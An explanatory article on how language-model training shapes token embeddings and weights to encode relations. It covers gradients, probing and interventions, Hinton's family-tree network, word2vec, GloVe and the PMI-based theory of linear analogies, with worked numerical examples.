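# How token embeddings and network weights encode higher-level relationships during language model training

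## What training changes in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it on that task alone. An algorithm goes through billions of passages, compares the network's probabilities with the piece that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers inside the network to make that piece slightly more probable next time. Although this procedure includes no explicit instruction about meaning, the trained network's vectors for weekdays, countries or family members form regular patterns. The network can also name the capitals of many countries, which suggests that its weights compute something like a general "capital of" relationship.

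Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have looked for higher-level relationships both in the vectors that represent words and in the weights that transform those vectors. The idea that a network could learn relationships through prediction dates from 1986. Training changes both the vectors and the weights through the same kind of update.

### One sentence through a transformer

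Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass vectors through a stack of similar layers. Before the network runs, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts text such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, each a word or part of a word. This example treats each word as one token. The tokenizer looks up each token's number in a vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in older models and often several times as many in newer ones.

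The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's embedding. "France" enters the network as the same row in every sentence. With 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per row, the matrix holds about 38 million numbers. These are parameters, like the weights deeper in the network, so they start out random and change only through training. Training "places" a token near another, such as "France" near "Spain", by updating the numbers in their rows, without an engineer deciding which tokens should be close.

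Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) expresses the result as the sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of all the attention modules and the outputs of all the MLP layers. The hidden state at a position after a given layer is the running total up to that layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. To update the hidden state at "is", the network takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position up to and including "is". It leaves out later positions because the model has to predict them. It then scales the dot products, converts them into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these to compute a weighted sum of the values, which it multiplies by one more matrix. The embedding of "is" has nothing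 to do with geography, but after attention its hidden state can contain information from "France" and "capital".

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. In the standard form, one matrix maps the hidden state to a longer vector, a nonlinear function transforms each entry (for instance, by setting negative numbers to zero), and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

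After the last layer, and a final rescaling, comes the vector h, the final hidden state. The unembedding matrix has a row w_v for every token v, and the score of that token, its logit, is the dot product h·w_v. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(h·w_v) / Σ_u exp(h·w_u)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. "Paris" gets the highest probability when the final hidden state at "is" has a larger dot product with the row for "Paris" than with any other row. The model makes such a prediction at every position at once, so at "France" it computes probabilities for the token after "The capital of France".

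### The loss and the two pushes

Training needs one number that measures how bad a prediction was. This number, the loss, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave to the true next token y. The loss rises as that probability falls, and Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, also calls it surprisal. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of log 50,000, or about 10.8. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports a test loss of 2.68 for a conventional model with 760 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the right token out of some 50,000.

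To lower the loss, the training algorithm computes its gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way. The calculation starts at the logits. Write δ_v for 1 if v is the true next token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token v is then p_v − δ_v, the probability the model gave minus the probability it should have given. Since the logit is a dot product of two vectors, the error passes to both of them:

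- the unembedding row w_v has the gradient (p_v − δ_v)h;
- the hidden state h has the gradient Σ_v (p_v − δ_v)w_v.

A step against the gradient moves the correct token's row towards h and every other row away from it, with the largest moves away for tokens to which the model wrongly gave a high probability. The gradient with respect to h is Σ_v p_v w_v − w_y, the probability-weighted average of all the rows minus the correct token's row, so the step also moves h towards the correct token's row and away from that average. As the predicted probability of the correct token approaches 1, both updates shrink to zero.

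The final hidden state is not a parameter, so training cannot update it directly. Instead, backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first, carrying the gradient back through the MLP layers and attention modules. The change to each weight matrix depends on the gradient at its output and the vector at its input. The gradient also reaches the embeddings of the tokens in the context and changes their rows in the embedding matrix. An error in the prediction made at "is" can therefore change the row for "France", several layers down and one position back. The row for "Peru" does not change, because "Peru" was not in the context, but every row of the unembedding matrix changes slightly at every prediction.

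Many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, which is called weight tying. *Stop Jostling* (2026) separates the updates to a token's row in this shared matrix into three kinds: those made when the token appears in the context, when it is the correct next token, and when it is an incorrect candidate. The rest of this explanation treats the input and output matrices as separate.

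### One step with numbers

A model with no layers, where the hidden state is the embedding itself, shows what these pushes do to embeddings. Its two possible outputs are A, with the unembedding row (1, 0), and B, with the row (0, 1). Its two input tokens have the embeddings e1 = (0.2, 0) and e2 = (0, 0.2). These embeddings are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, is 0. In the training data, A follows both inputs.

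For e1, the logits are 0.2 for A and 0 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.55. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is (0.55 − 1)·(1, 0) + 0.45·(0, 1) = (−0.45, 0.45), so a step of size 1 against it adds (0.45, −0.45) to the embedding. For e2, B has the higher logit, so the error and the update are both larger.

| Input | Before | Probability of A | Push | After | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
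| e1 | (0.20, 0) | 0.55 | (0.45, −0.45) | (0.65, −0.45) | 0.75 |
| e2 | (0, 0.20) | 0.45 | (0.55, −0.55) | (0.55, −0.35) | 0.71 |

The cosine similarity of the two inputs has risen from 0 to above 0.99, and the distance between them has halved. Neither input ever appeared in the other's context, and the calculation never compared them. Their embeddings became similar because the same token follows both. If B had followed the second input instead, the second input's embedding would have moved to (−0.45, 0.65), and the similarity would have been −0.94.

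The table keeps the output vectors fixed, but a real training step changes them too. The combined updates from both examples move A to (1.09, 0.11) and B to (−0.09, 0.89), so A moves towards the inputs it follows and B moves away from them.

The example exaggerates the effect because its starting vectors are short. If the embeddings had length 2 instead of 0.2, the same step would raise the similarity only to 0.57, because the starting vectors would still dominate the sum.

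### From one step to a corpus

A token has many successors across a corpus, and the pushes from all of them add up. Yao and his co-authors calculate the total for the direct path, the part of the gradient that goes from the unembedding to the embedding without passing through any layer. The part of the push that comes from the correct answers equals the token's frequency times an average of the unembedding rows, weighted by how often each token comes next. Two tokens with the same successors in the same proportions therefore get a push in the same direction, and the more common one gets a bigger push. This is the simplest way for co-occurrence statistics, the counts of which words appear together, to enter the vectors.

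A full transformer has paths through attention and MLP layers as well as the direct path, so the simple rule may not hold there. Yao and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens and examined the 200 most frequent tokens. At each stage of training, they measured how strongly the similarity between pairs of tokens' embeddings correlated with the similarity between their next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from almost zero to a peak early in training, then fell to a lower but stable level. The rule appears to describe early training well but later training only in part. Their theory also assumes small starting weights, the condition that made the result of the two-input example so simple.

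The rule can also delay learning. In one controlled task, the model receives two numbers, and the answer is their sum plus one, wrapping around to zero at a fixed limit. Across all pairs, each number precedes every answer equally often, so the early updates pushed all the number embeddings into nearly the same direction. The model made no progress until statistics involving both numbers together began to shape the embeddings. Such tokens can't be distinguished by their successors alone, only by context, which influences the embeddings through the network's layers.

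The weight matrices take in corpus statistics by the same arithmetic. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, study a transformer with attention but no MLP layers, in which each token enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. At the start such a model gives every token the probability 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Put that into the gradient for the unembedding, average over the corpus, and the weight linking token i to token j grows in proportion to

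P(i) · (P(j | i) − 1/V)

where P(i) is the frequency of i and P(j | i) is the share of its occurrences that have j next. The output matrix thus begins as a table of which words follow which, corrected for chance. Im and colleagues prove that with small starting weights the matrix stays close to this form for a limited number of steps. The attention weights follow more slowly, since their own gradients depend on the matrices that have already grown. The value matrices combine the table of successors with a second one, of which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text, and it is through this second table that "France" can become linked to "Paris" without standing next to it.

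The choice of training algorithm also affects the vectors. The errors p_v − δ_v add up to zero over the vocabulary, so under plain gradient descent the updates to the unembedding rows cancel and the average row stays the same. Most developers use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step and so enlarges the steps of rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that the updates then no longer cancel, and the vectors drift together away from the origin. In their models with tied weights and 20 billion training tokens, the correlation between vector similarity and human judgments of word similarity was 0.05 or less. A version of Adam that scales all tokens equally raised it to about 0.57. The cosine similarity of two words' vectors in a trained model can therefore reflect this shared drift as much as it reflects the words themselves.

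### Three forms of a relation function

Similar embeddings for similar tokens are one kind of structure, and relations are another. A relation is a link that holds for many pairs, such as "capital of". Researchers write each instance as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital of, Paris). A relation function is a computation that maps the subject's vector to the object's vector. A network could store two hundred capitals as unconnected facts, so the term "relation function" is informative only when the same computation works for many pairs, preferably including pairs that weren't used to find it.

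The simplest candidate adds the same vector r for every country: object ≈ subject + r. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) traces this additive form to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013 on pairs such as male and female or country and capital. Adding the same vector to two different subjects always gives two different results, so addition cannot take both Lyon and Marseille exactly to France.

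A recent test suggests that representing a relation as a fixed vector also fails where one might expect it to work. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of the small model gemma-2-2b-it to build vectors for 18 water words, from "ice" to "steam", and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. Within each set, they subtracted the vectors of colder items from those of warmer ones. If "warmer" were a fixed vector, all these differences would point the same way and their cosine similarities would be near 1. The average was 0.16 among the water words and 0.24 among the temperatures. Going from ice to steam changes more than temperature, which could explain the figure for water, but that explanation hardly applies to the temperatures. The two sets did share some structure in how their differences were arranged. The pattern of which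 differences resembled which agreed across the sets with a rank correlation of 0.62, against an average of 0.31 after random relabelling.

Multiplying by a matrix is more flexible than simple addition. Each relation has its own matrix W, and object ≈ W·subject. The same 2025 paper credits this form to Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001, who represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices. A matrix can rotate a vector, stretch it, or discard part of it. If W keeps the part of a city's vector that encodes the country and drops the rest, it maps both Lyon and Marseille to France. Researchers usually add a constant vector as well, which makes simple addition the special case in which W leaves the subject's vector unchanged.

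In the third form, the network selects an attribute that the subject's vector already contains. Suppose the vector for France holds its capital, language and continent in different parts. The relation in the prompt then determines which part goes on to the output. One MLP unit can illustrate this. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that carries an attribute, and let r be 1 if the relation in the prompt matches that attribute and 0 if it does not. The unit computes x + r − 1 and replaces negative results with 0, so it outputs x when r is 1 and 0 when r is 0. In this form, one set of weights serves many relations, with the relation as an input alongside the subject, whereas the matrix form needs a separate W for each relation.

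*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues in which a one-layer model stored each subject as a sum of its attributes, and a small MLP selected one according to the relation. For any one fixed relation, this selection can look just like applying a matrix to the subject's vector. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied matrices fitted to one relation to the subjects of other relations and found that the matrices extract broad shared properties. For example, the matrices for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both extract a general "country of" property. This looks more like reading a property that the subject's vector already holds than like a computation specific to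 each relation.

### Present in the vector, or used by the model

Claims like these rest on measurements inside the network, and different kinds of measurement support different conclusions. One kind is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression fitted to hidden states. To test for grammatical number, a researcher collects hidden states from many sentences, labels each as singular or plural, fits the classifier on some of them and checks it on the rest. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a vector can also contain information that no linear readout recovers.

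A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs the sum of three numbers. Of its three hidden units, the first holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third input. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units contain 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly, but the network does not add in two stages. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output, and the network would still output 9 if the 5 were replaced with 500.

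Probe results are easier to misread in large models. A probe may succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Careful studies therefore run control probes. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared its probes with others trained on the untrained network, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random vectors. Such controls rule out a trivial success, but they don't show whether later layers use the information the probe found. That information also may not appear in the model's output, partly because the unembedding develops at its own pace.

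Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires a causal intervention, which means changing a vector or component inside the model, leaving everything else alone, and observing the output. Trott and a co-author did this for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Some heads attended strongly from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated". This was only a correlation, so they disabled those heads and found that the model separated the meanings less well than when they disabled randomly chosen heads. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes amnesic probing, an intervention for information spread over a whole vector. It removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a property, then measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

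A probe that decodes a property well often fails to give the right direction for an intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fitted ordinary least-squares probes to a toy transformer and to Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. The probes decoded their targets well, but changing the hidden state along the probes' directions did not change the model's behaviour as it should have. In the toy transformer this happened even with exhaustive data, so a shortage of examples was not the cause. Probes with a penalty on large coefficients, chosen by how well interventions worked, were mostly faithful.

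Interventions can also miss a component's role in a computation, because removing that component alone may have little effect. In the larger models that Trott examined, disabling the chosen heads weakened the behaviour but did not eliminate it, because other heads did overlapping work.

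## Word vectors and analogies, from 1986

### Hinton's family trees

In 1986 backpropagation was new, and it was unclear whether a network trained with it would find useful features or only memorise its examples. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested this on two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Hinton wrote the trees as 104 triples, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer), using twelve relations from father and mother to nephew and niece.

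The network received a person and a relation and had to output the right person or people. Each person was encoded as one active unit out of 24, so no two people's inputs were more alike than any other two. These 24 units fed a group of only six, and the weights between them formed a small embedding matrix with one row of six numbers per person. The relation passed through its own group of six units. Two further hidden layers combined the two groups and led to 24 output units, one for each person.

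Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and kept four for testing. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. The network answered all four unseen questions correctly the first time and three of four the second.

Hinton then examined what the six person units had learned to encode. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, although no input named a generation or a branch. Most of the units ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two families had similar vectors, and a regularity learned from one family carried over to the other. Hinton hadn't expected that none of the six units would encode a person's sex. His explanation is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt must be a woman, so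 the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the six relation units encoded the sex of the answer.

Encoding each person's generation lets the network store many facts at once. A husband belongs to the same generation as his wife, so a hidden unit that combines "oldest generation" with "relation within a generation" can narrow down the answer for several people. Hinton called this a micro-inference. Such a unit is possible only if the person vectors contain generation in a usable form, so the vectors and the weights that used them had to develop together.

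A method that relied on direct correlation between inputs and outputs would have favoured the wrong people, because the first person in each held-out fact had never appeared with the correct answer during training but had appeared with other answers. However, four questions make a very small test, and Hinton worked out the units' roles by inspecting their weights, without a causal intervention. He and Paccanaro later gave the name "linear relational embedding" to the representation of a relation as a matrix.

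### From listed facts to running text

Hinton's network received the relation as an input, but relations aren't labeled in ordinary text. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word from learned vectors for the few words before it. This language model already had an embedding matrix, but it was slow to train because each prediction required a score for every word in the vocabulary.

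word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, removed the hidden layer and replaced the full prediction with a cheaper task. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns two vectors for each word, a word vector w and a context vector c. The algorithm goes through the corpus and picks pairs of words that occur within a few positions of each other. For each such pair (i, j), it reduces

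log(1 + exp(−w_i·c_j))

which falls as the dot product of the two vectors rises. It also draws k words at random to serve as false neighbours, and for each of these it reduces log(1 + exp(w_i·c_j)), which falls as the dot product falls. Real neighbours therefore end up with high dot products and random pairs with low ones. After training, users generally keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

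GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, instead starts by counting how often each pair of words co-occurs in the corpus. It then fits word vectors so that each pair's dot product, plus a separate constant for each word, matches the logarithm of that pair's count.

### The king and queen test

Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between their vectors often matched across pairs of words with the same relationship. In the standard example, the task is to find the word that relates to "king" as "woman" relates to "man". The program computes king − man + woman and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, ideally "queen". Their benchmark contains 19,544 questions of this form. Some are about facts, such as capitals and countries, and others are about grammar, such as "hand" to "hands" and "rat" to "rats". In 2013 they reported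 that skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers answered 55% of the factual questions and 59% of the grammatical ones correctly.

Those are impressive scores for a task the training never included, but the test is easier than it looks because the scoring excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. Without that rule, the answer would often be "king". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, so subtracting one and adding the other moves "king" only a short way. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that a model can therefore score well even if the arithmetic contributes nothing. If "rats" is already the nearest neighbour of "rat", for example, excluding "rat" is enough to make "rats" the answer.

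Another criticism is that the test doesn't measure whether the differences are equal in length. The arithmetic is exact only if the four words form a parallelogram, with the step from "man" to "woman" equal to the step from "king" to "queen" in both direction and length. The steps might instead be parallel but differ in length. There would still be a direction for gender, but the step from one pair would overshoot or fall short in another. Word vectors can pass the test in either case, as long as no other word is closer to the result than the correct one.

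A better check is to compare the difference vectors directly, without excluding any words. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* for each category in the benchmark, using around 30 word pairs at a time. They computed the dot products between all the differences and examined the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Identical differences would give one nonzero eigenvalue, and unrelated ones would give a broad spread. They found one large eigenvalue well above a spread that looked like random noise. In every category, this eigenvalue corresponded closely to the average difference vector, and categories where it stood out more from the noise had higher test scores.

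So each of these relations has a shared step, but every pair adds a good deal of noise to it, and the accuracy scores don't show how much. As Karkada and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors fell sharply, while accuracy often stayed high. The vectors of all the other words had also moved further away, so the right word was still the nearest despite the larger error.

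### Dot products and chance

The first step towards explaining the arithmetic is to find out what the dot products become. Levy and Goldberg worked this out for word2vec in 2014. Take one pair of words and let x be the dot product of their vectors. The pair turns up as real neighbours with probability P_ij, and as a random pair at a rate of k·P_i·P_j, where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words. Its total contribution to the loss is

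P_ij log(1 + exp(−x)) + k P_i P_j log(1 + exp(x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(x) = P_ij / (k P_i P_j), and therefore

x = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less. With enough dimensions, word2vec would thus reproduce the whole table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. It factorises that table into word vectors and context vectors, although it never computes the table.

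This turns the question about vectors into one about word counts. GloVe's authors suggested an answer. Let x now be any word in the vocabulary, and compare how often it occurs near each of the four words in the analogy. Their conjecture was that

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

For "crown", both ratios should be near 1. For "he", both should be well above 1, and by about the same factor.

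The arithmetic follows if the ratios are exactly equal and the vectors reproduce PMI exactly. The logarithm of p(x | king)/p(x | queen) is PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen), because the frequency of x cancels. Replacing each PMI value with a dot product gives

c_x · (king − queen − man + woman) = 0

for every word x in the vocabulary. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of 0 with all of them. The expression in brackets is then zero, and king − man + woman = queen.

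This argument assumes the ratios match without explaining why they should. It also assumes the model can reproduce the full table perfectly, but a real model has a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and can't come close.

### Theories of why the ratios match

Arora and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a text follows a topic vector that drifts slowly through the space, and that words whose vectors align with it are more likely to appear. If word vectors spread out evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their PMI even with few dimensions, and small errors in the ratios tend to average out. The weak point is the assumption of even spread, which implies that the PMI table has a set of nearly equal eigenvalues. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out that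 the actual eigenvalues vary widely and that the largest ones belong to patterns with recognisable meanings, which is hard to reconcile with an even spread.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, avoid any assumption about how the vectors spread out. They define a modified measure for two words,

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that the squared distance between the words' vectors falls in a straight line as this number rises. A parallelogram has opposite sides of equal length. An exact analogy therefore requires that king–queen and man–woman have the same csPMI, that king–man and queen–woman do too, and that the four words lie in one plane.

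Their proof assumes that the embeddings reconstruct the PMI table exactly, that word vectors and context vectors have the same geometry up to scale, and that every word is equally likely to appear again near itself. The last assumption is roughly true at best. In Wikipedia, the correlation between a word's frequency and how often it co-occurs with itself was 0.825, excluding words that never did so. The predicted link between csPMI and distance held in real embeddings with a correlation above 0.50, which is moderate support for a relationship the theorem says is exact.

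A different line of work, begun by Gittens and colleagues in 2017, explains analogies through paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if they predict the same surrounding words. The first version of the theory required all words to be equally common, which is far from true of any language. Allen and Hospedales removed that condition in 2019. In their version, the analogy holds when "king" and "woman" together predict the same context words as "queen" and "man" together. Error terms measure any departure from this, and the arithmetic is more accurate when the errors are smaller. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that the errors are small in practice.

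### The matrix that word2vec approximates

A model with too few dimensions must leave out most of the PMI table, and word2vec does not seem to keep the part that would minimize squared error. Karkada and colleagues tested this on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. word2vec scored 68.0% on the analogy benchmark, compared with 8.4% for vectors built from the closest least-squares approximation to the PMI table.

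The problem comes from pairs of words that rarely or never occur together. As a pair's co-occurrence approaches zero, its PMI goes to minus infinity, and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on these extreme entries. An older remedy, replacing all negative values with zero, raised the score to 50.6%.

Karkada and colleagues instead simplified the loss before solving it. At the start of training the vectors are short and the dot products near zero, and there the curve log(1 + exp(−x)) is close to a parabola. With this substitution, and with equal weights on real and random pairs, the loss for one pair of words becomes proportional to

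P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x)

The minimum is no longer at the PMI. It is at

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

which is the difference between actual and chance co-occurrence, divided by their average. For pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, M* and PMI are nearly the same. They separate at the extremes, where M* cannot go beyond −2 or 2.

| Actual co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | M* |
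|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −1.64 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Ten times | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| A hundred times | 4.61 | 1.96 |

Two further simplifications make the problem solvable. Each word gets one vector instead of two, and the algorithm weights the pairs so that all of them count equally in the loss. This weighting has a similar effect to word2vec's practice of skipping very common words. Apart from constants, the total loss is then the sum of (w_i·w_j − M*_ij)² over all pairs of words, and the best solution is a standard result in linear algebra. The matrix M* splits into modes, which are independent patterns across the vocabulary, each with a number λ for its strength. The best d-dimensional model keeps only the d strongest modes. The k-th coordinate of a word's vector is then that word's value in the k-th mode, multiplied by the square root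 of λ_k.

The same mathematics gives the order of learning. Suppose the vectors have already lined up with the modes, and let u be the strength a mode has reached in them so far. Then u changes at the rate

du/dt = u(λ − u)

While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate λ. Growth slows as u approaches λ and stops there, so the curve is S-shaped. A mode that starts at strength u₀ reaches about half its final strength after time (1/λ)·log(λ/u₀). If two modes have final strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.0001, the stronger is half learned at about time 5, when the weaker has reached about 1.4% of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned at about time 9.2. Earlier work on deep linear networks found the same kind of curve.

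Karkada and colleagues argue that vectors with small random starting values first turn towards the strongest modes while still very short, and that the formula applies after that. They give a derivation for this step but say it still needs a rigorous proof. In their experiments, the simplified model followed the predicted curves closely. In word2vec itself, the modes mixed slightly as they grew, but the overall course of learning was much the same.

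The final vectors also matched well. The simplified model scored 65.1% on analogies, and vectors computed directly from M*, without training, scored 66.3%. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity was within 0.02 of word2vec's on both standard tests. These experiments cover about half of the benchmark, because the rest uses words outside the 10,000-word vocabulary, and the theory applies only when each word has a single vector. Within those limits, the 66.3% score is strong evidence that M* contains nearly everything word2vec uses for this task.

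The strongest modes correspond to broad topics in Wikipedia. The words closest to the first mode are personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank". The second mode corresponds to government and the third to geography. By the hundredth mode, the nearest words have no obvious theme. A relation like past tense, measured as the average difference between the vectors for pairs such as "went" and "going", combines a handful of strong modes, many of which relate to history or change over time.

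This also explains the noise in the difference vectors. As training adds modes, the vectors first capture more of the step that all the pairs share. Later modes add mostly variation between individual pairs, which makes the shared step harder to distinguish. Adding dimensions to a fully trained model has the same effect as training a large model for longer.

### Words as lists of attributes

We can tell from M* which patterns word2vec learns, but not why language contains patterns that support analogies. Korchinski and colleagues propose that words behave as if each were a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear around it.

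They write the attributes as +1 and −1. In the simplest case both values of an attribute are equally common, and each attribute k has a signal strength s_k between 0 and 1. If two words agree on the attribute, their co-occurrence goes up by a factor of 1 + s_k. If they disagree, it goes down by a factor of 1 − s_k. The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence for words with attributes a and b is then a product with one factor for each attribute:

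M(i, j) = P_ij / (P_i P_j) = (1 + s_1 a_1 b_1)(1 + s_2 a_2 b_2) … (1 + s_d a_d b_d)

This M is a plain ratio, whose logarithm is the PMI, and differs from M*.

The product explains why the ratios match. Two words that differ only in gender have the same factors for everything else, and these cancel in the ratio of their conditional probabilities. The remaining ratio depends only on gender, so it is the same for king and queen as for man and woman.

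Such a matrix has a Kronecker structure, meaning that it can be built by nesting small tables. For royalty and gender, each entry of a two-by-two royalty table is replaced with a two-by-two gender table multiplied by that entry. Each further attribute repeats this replacement. Each mode of the full matrix is a product of modes of the small tables, and its strength is the product of their strengths. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 256 modes. The first mode is constant across all words, eight others each follow one attribute, and the rest follow products of two or more attributes, such as gender times royalty.

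The product modes spoil analogies. Vector addition and subtraction solve analogies correctly when each attribute has its own coordinate, because changing a word's gender then changes only the gender coordinate. A coordinate for gender times royalty, however, changes in opposite directions for royal and non-royal words. If all the signals are weak and nearly equal, each product mode is weaker than every single-attribute mode, and a model with few enough dimensions leaves the products out. If the signals vary, a product mode can be stronger than a single-attribute mode. With strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the product of the first two attributes has strength 0.72 and enters the embedding before the third attribute.

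Taking the logarithm removes the product modes entirely, because it turns the product of factors into a sum. Each term in the sum is log(1 + s·ab), where ab is either +1 or −1. Any function of a number with only two possible values is a straight line through two points, so

log(1 + s·ab) = δ + γ·ab, with γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)) and δ = ½ log(1 − s²)

Each entry in the PMI table is therefore a constant plus the sum of γ_k a_k b_k over the attributes. This sum is the dot product of two vectors whose k-th coordinates are √γ_k·a_k and √γ_k·b_k. A word's embedding is its list of attributes with each entry rescaled, so analogies hold exactly for any signal strengths. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formula gains terms that depend on a or b alone, but the vectors are still linear in the attributes and analogies still hold exactly.

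### Two attributes worked through

The smallest example that contains an analogy has two attributes and four words. Let the signal for gender be 0.6 and for royalty 0.8. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so they co-occur at 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 times the chance rate. "King" and "man" share only gender, which gives 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. "King" and "woman" share neither, which gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

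For gender, γ = ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = ½ ln 4 = 0.693, and for royalty, γ = ½ ln(1.8/0.2) = ½ ln 9 = 1.099. The coordinates are the square roots of these values, 0.833 for gender and 1.048 for royalty, each with the sign of its attribute.

| Word | Gender coordinate | Royalty coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.833 | −1.048 |
| woman | +0.833 | −1.048 |
| king | −0.833 | +1.048 |
| queen | +0.833 | +1.048 |

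Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives −0.833 + 0.833 + 0.833 = 0.833 for gender and 1.048 + 1.048 − 1.048 = 1.048 for royalty, which are exactly the coordinates of "queen".

The two values of δ add up to −0.734, a constant that applies to every pair of words. For "king" and "queen", the dot product is −0.693 + 1.099 = 0.405. Adding the constant gives −0.329, which is the logarithm of 0.72. The constant does not affect the analogy, because anything all four vectors share appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in king − man + woman. That leaves one copy, the same as in "queen".

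Building the vectors from M without the logarithm gives a different result. M expands to 1 ± 0.6 for gender ± 0.8 for royalty ± 0.48 for their product. With three dimensions, the embedding holds the constant, royalty and gender, and the analogy is exact. Adding a fourth dimension, which holds the product, makes the embedding a more complete copy of the data but breaks the analogy. The fourth coordinate is ±√0.48, or about ±0.693, positive for "man" and "queen" and negative for "king" and "woman". In that coordinate, "king" − "man" + "woman" gives −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.693 = −2.078, while "queen" has +0.693. The resulting vector is 2.77 away from "queen", farther than it is from "king" (2.08) or "woman" (2.26).

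The standard test would not detect the failure, because it excludes "king", "man" and "woman" as answers, which would leave only "queen" in a four-word vocabulary.

### Wikipedia, noise and deleted pairs

Korchinski and colleagues compared the two kinds of embedding using Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. Averaged over the benchmark's categories, vectors from the logarithm did better than vectors from M, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions increased, as the model predicts for PMI. This seems to conflict with the 8.4% that Karkada and colleagues measured for PMI. Korchinski's group added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, which probably explains the difference. A pair of words that never occurs together then gets −4.6 instead of minus infinity, so it has much less influence on the fit, roughly as it does in M*.

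Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, and their counts are noisy. In simulations with twelve attributes, the researchers deleted 85% of the words at random, which removed over 97% of the table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies from the logarithm still worked very well once the embedding had at least twelve dimensions, because each attribute affects entries all over the table, while random errors in separate entries mostly cancel. With too many dimensions, however, the embedding starts to include modes that are only noise, and accuracy falls.

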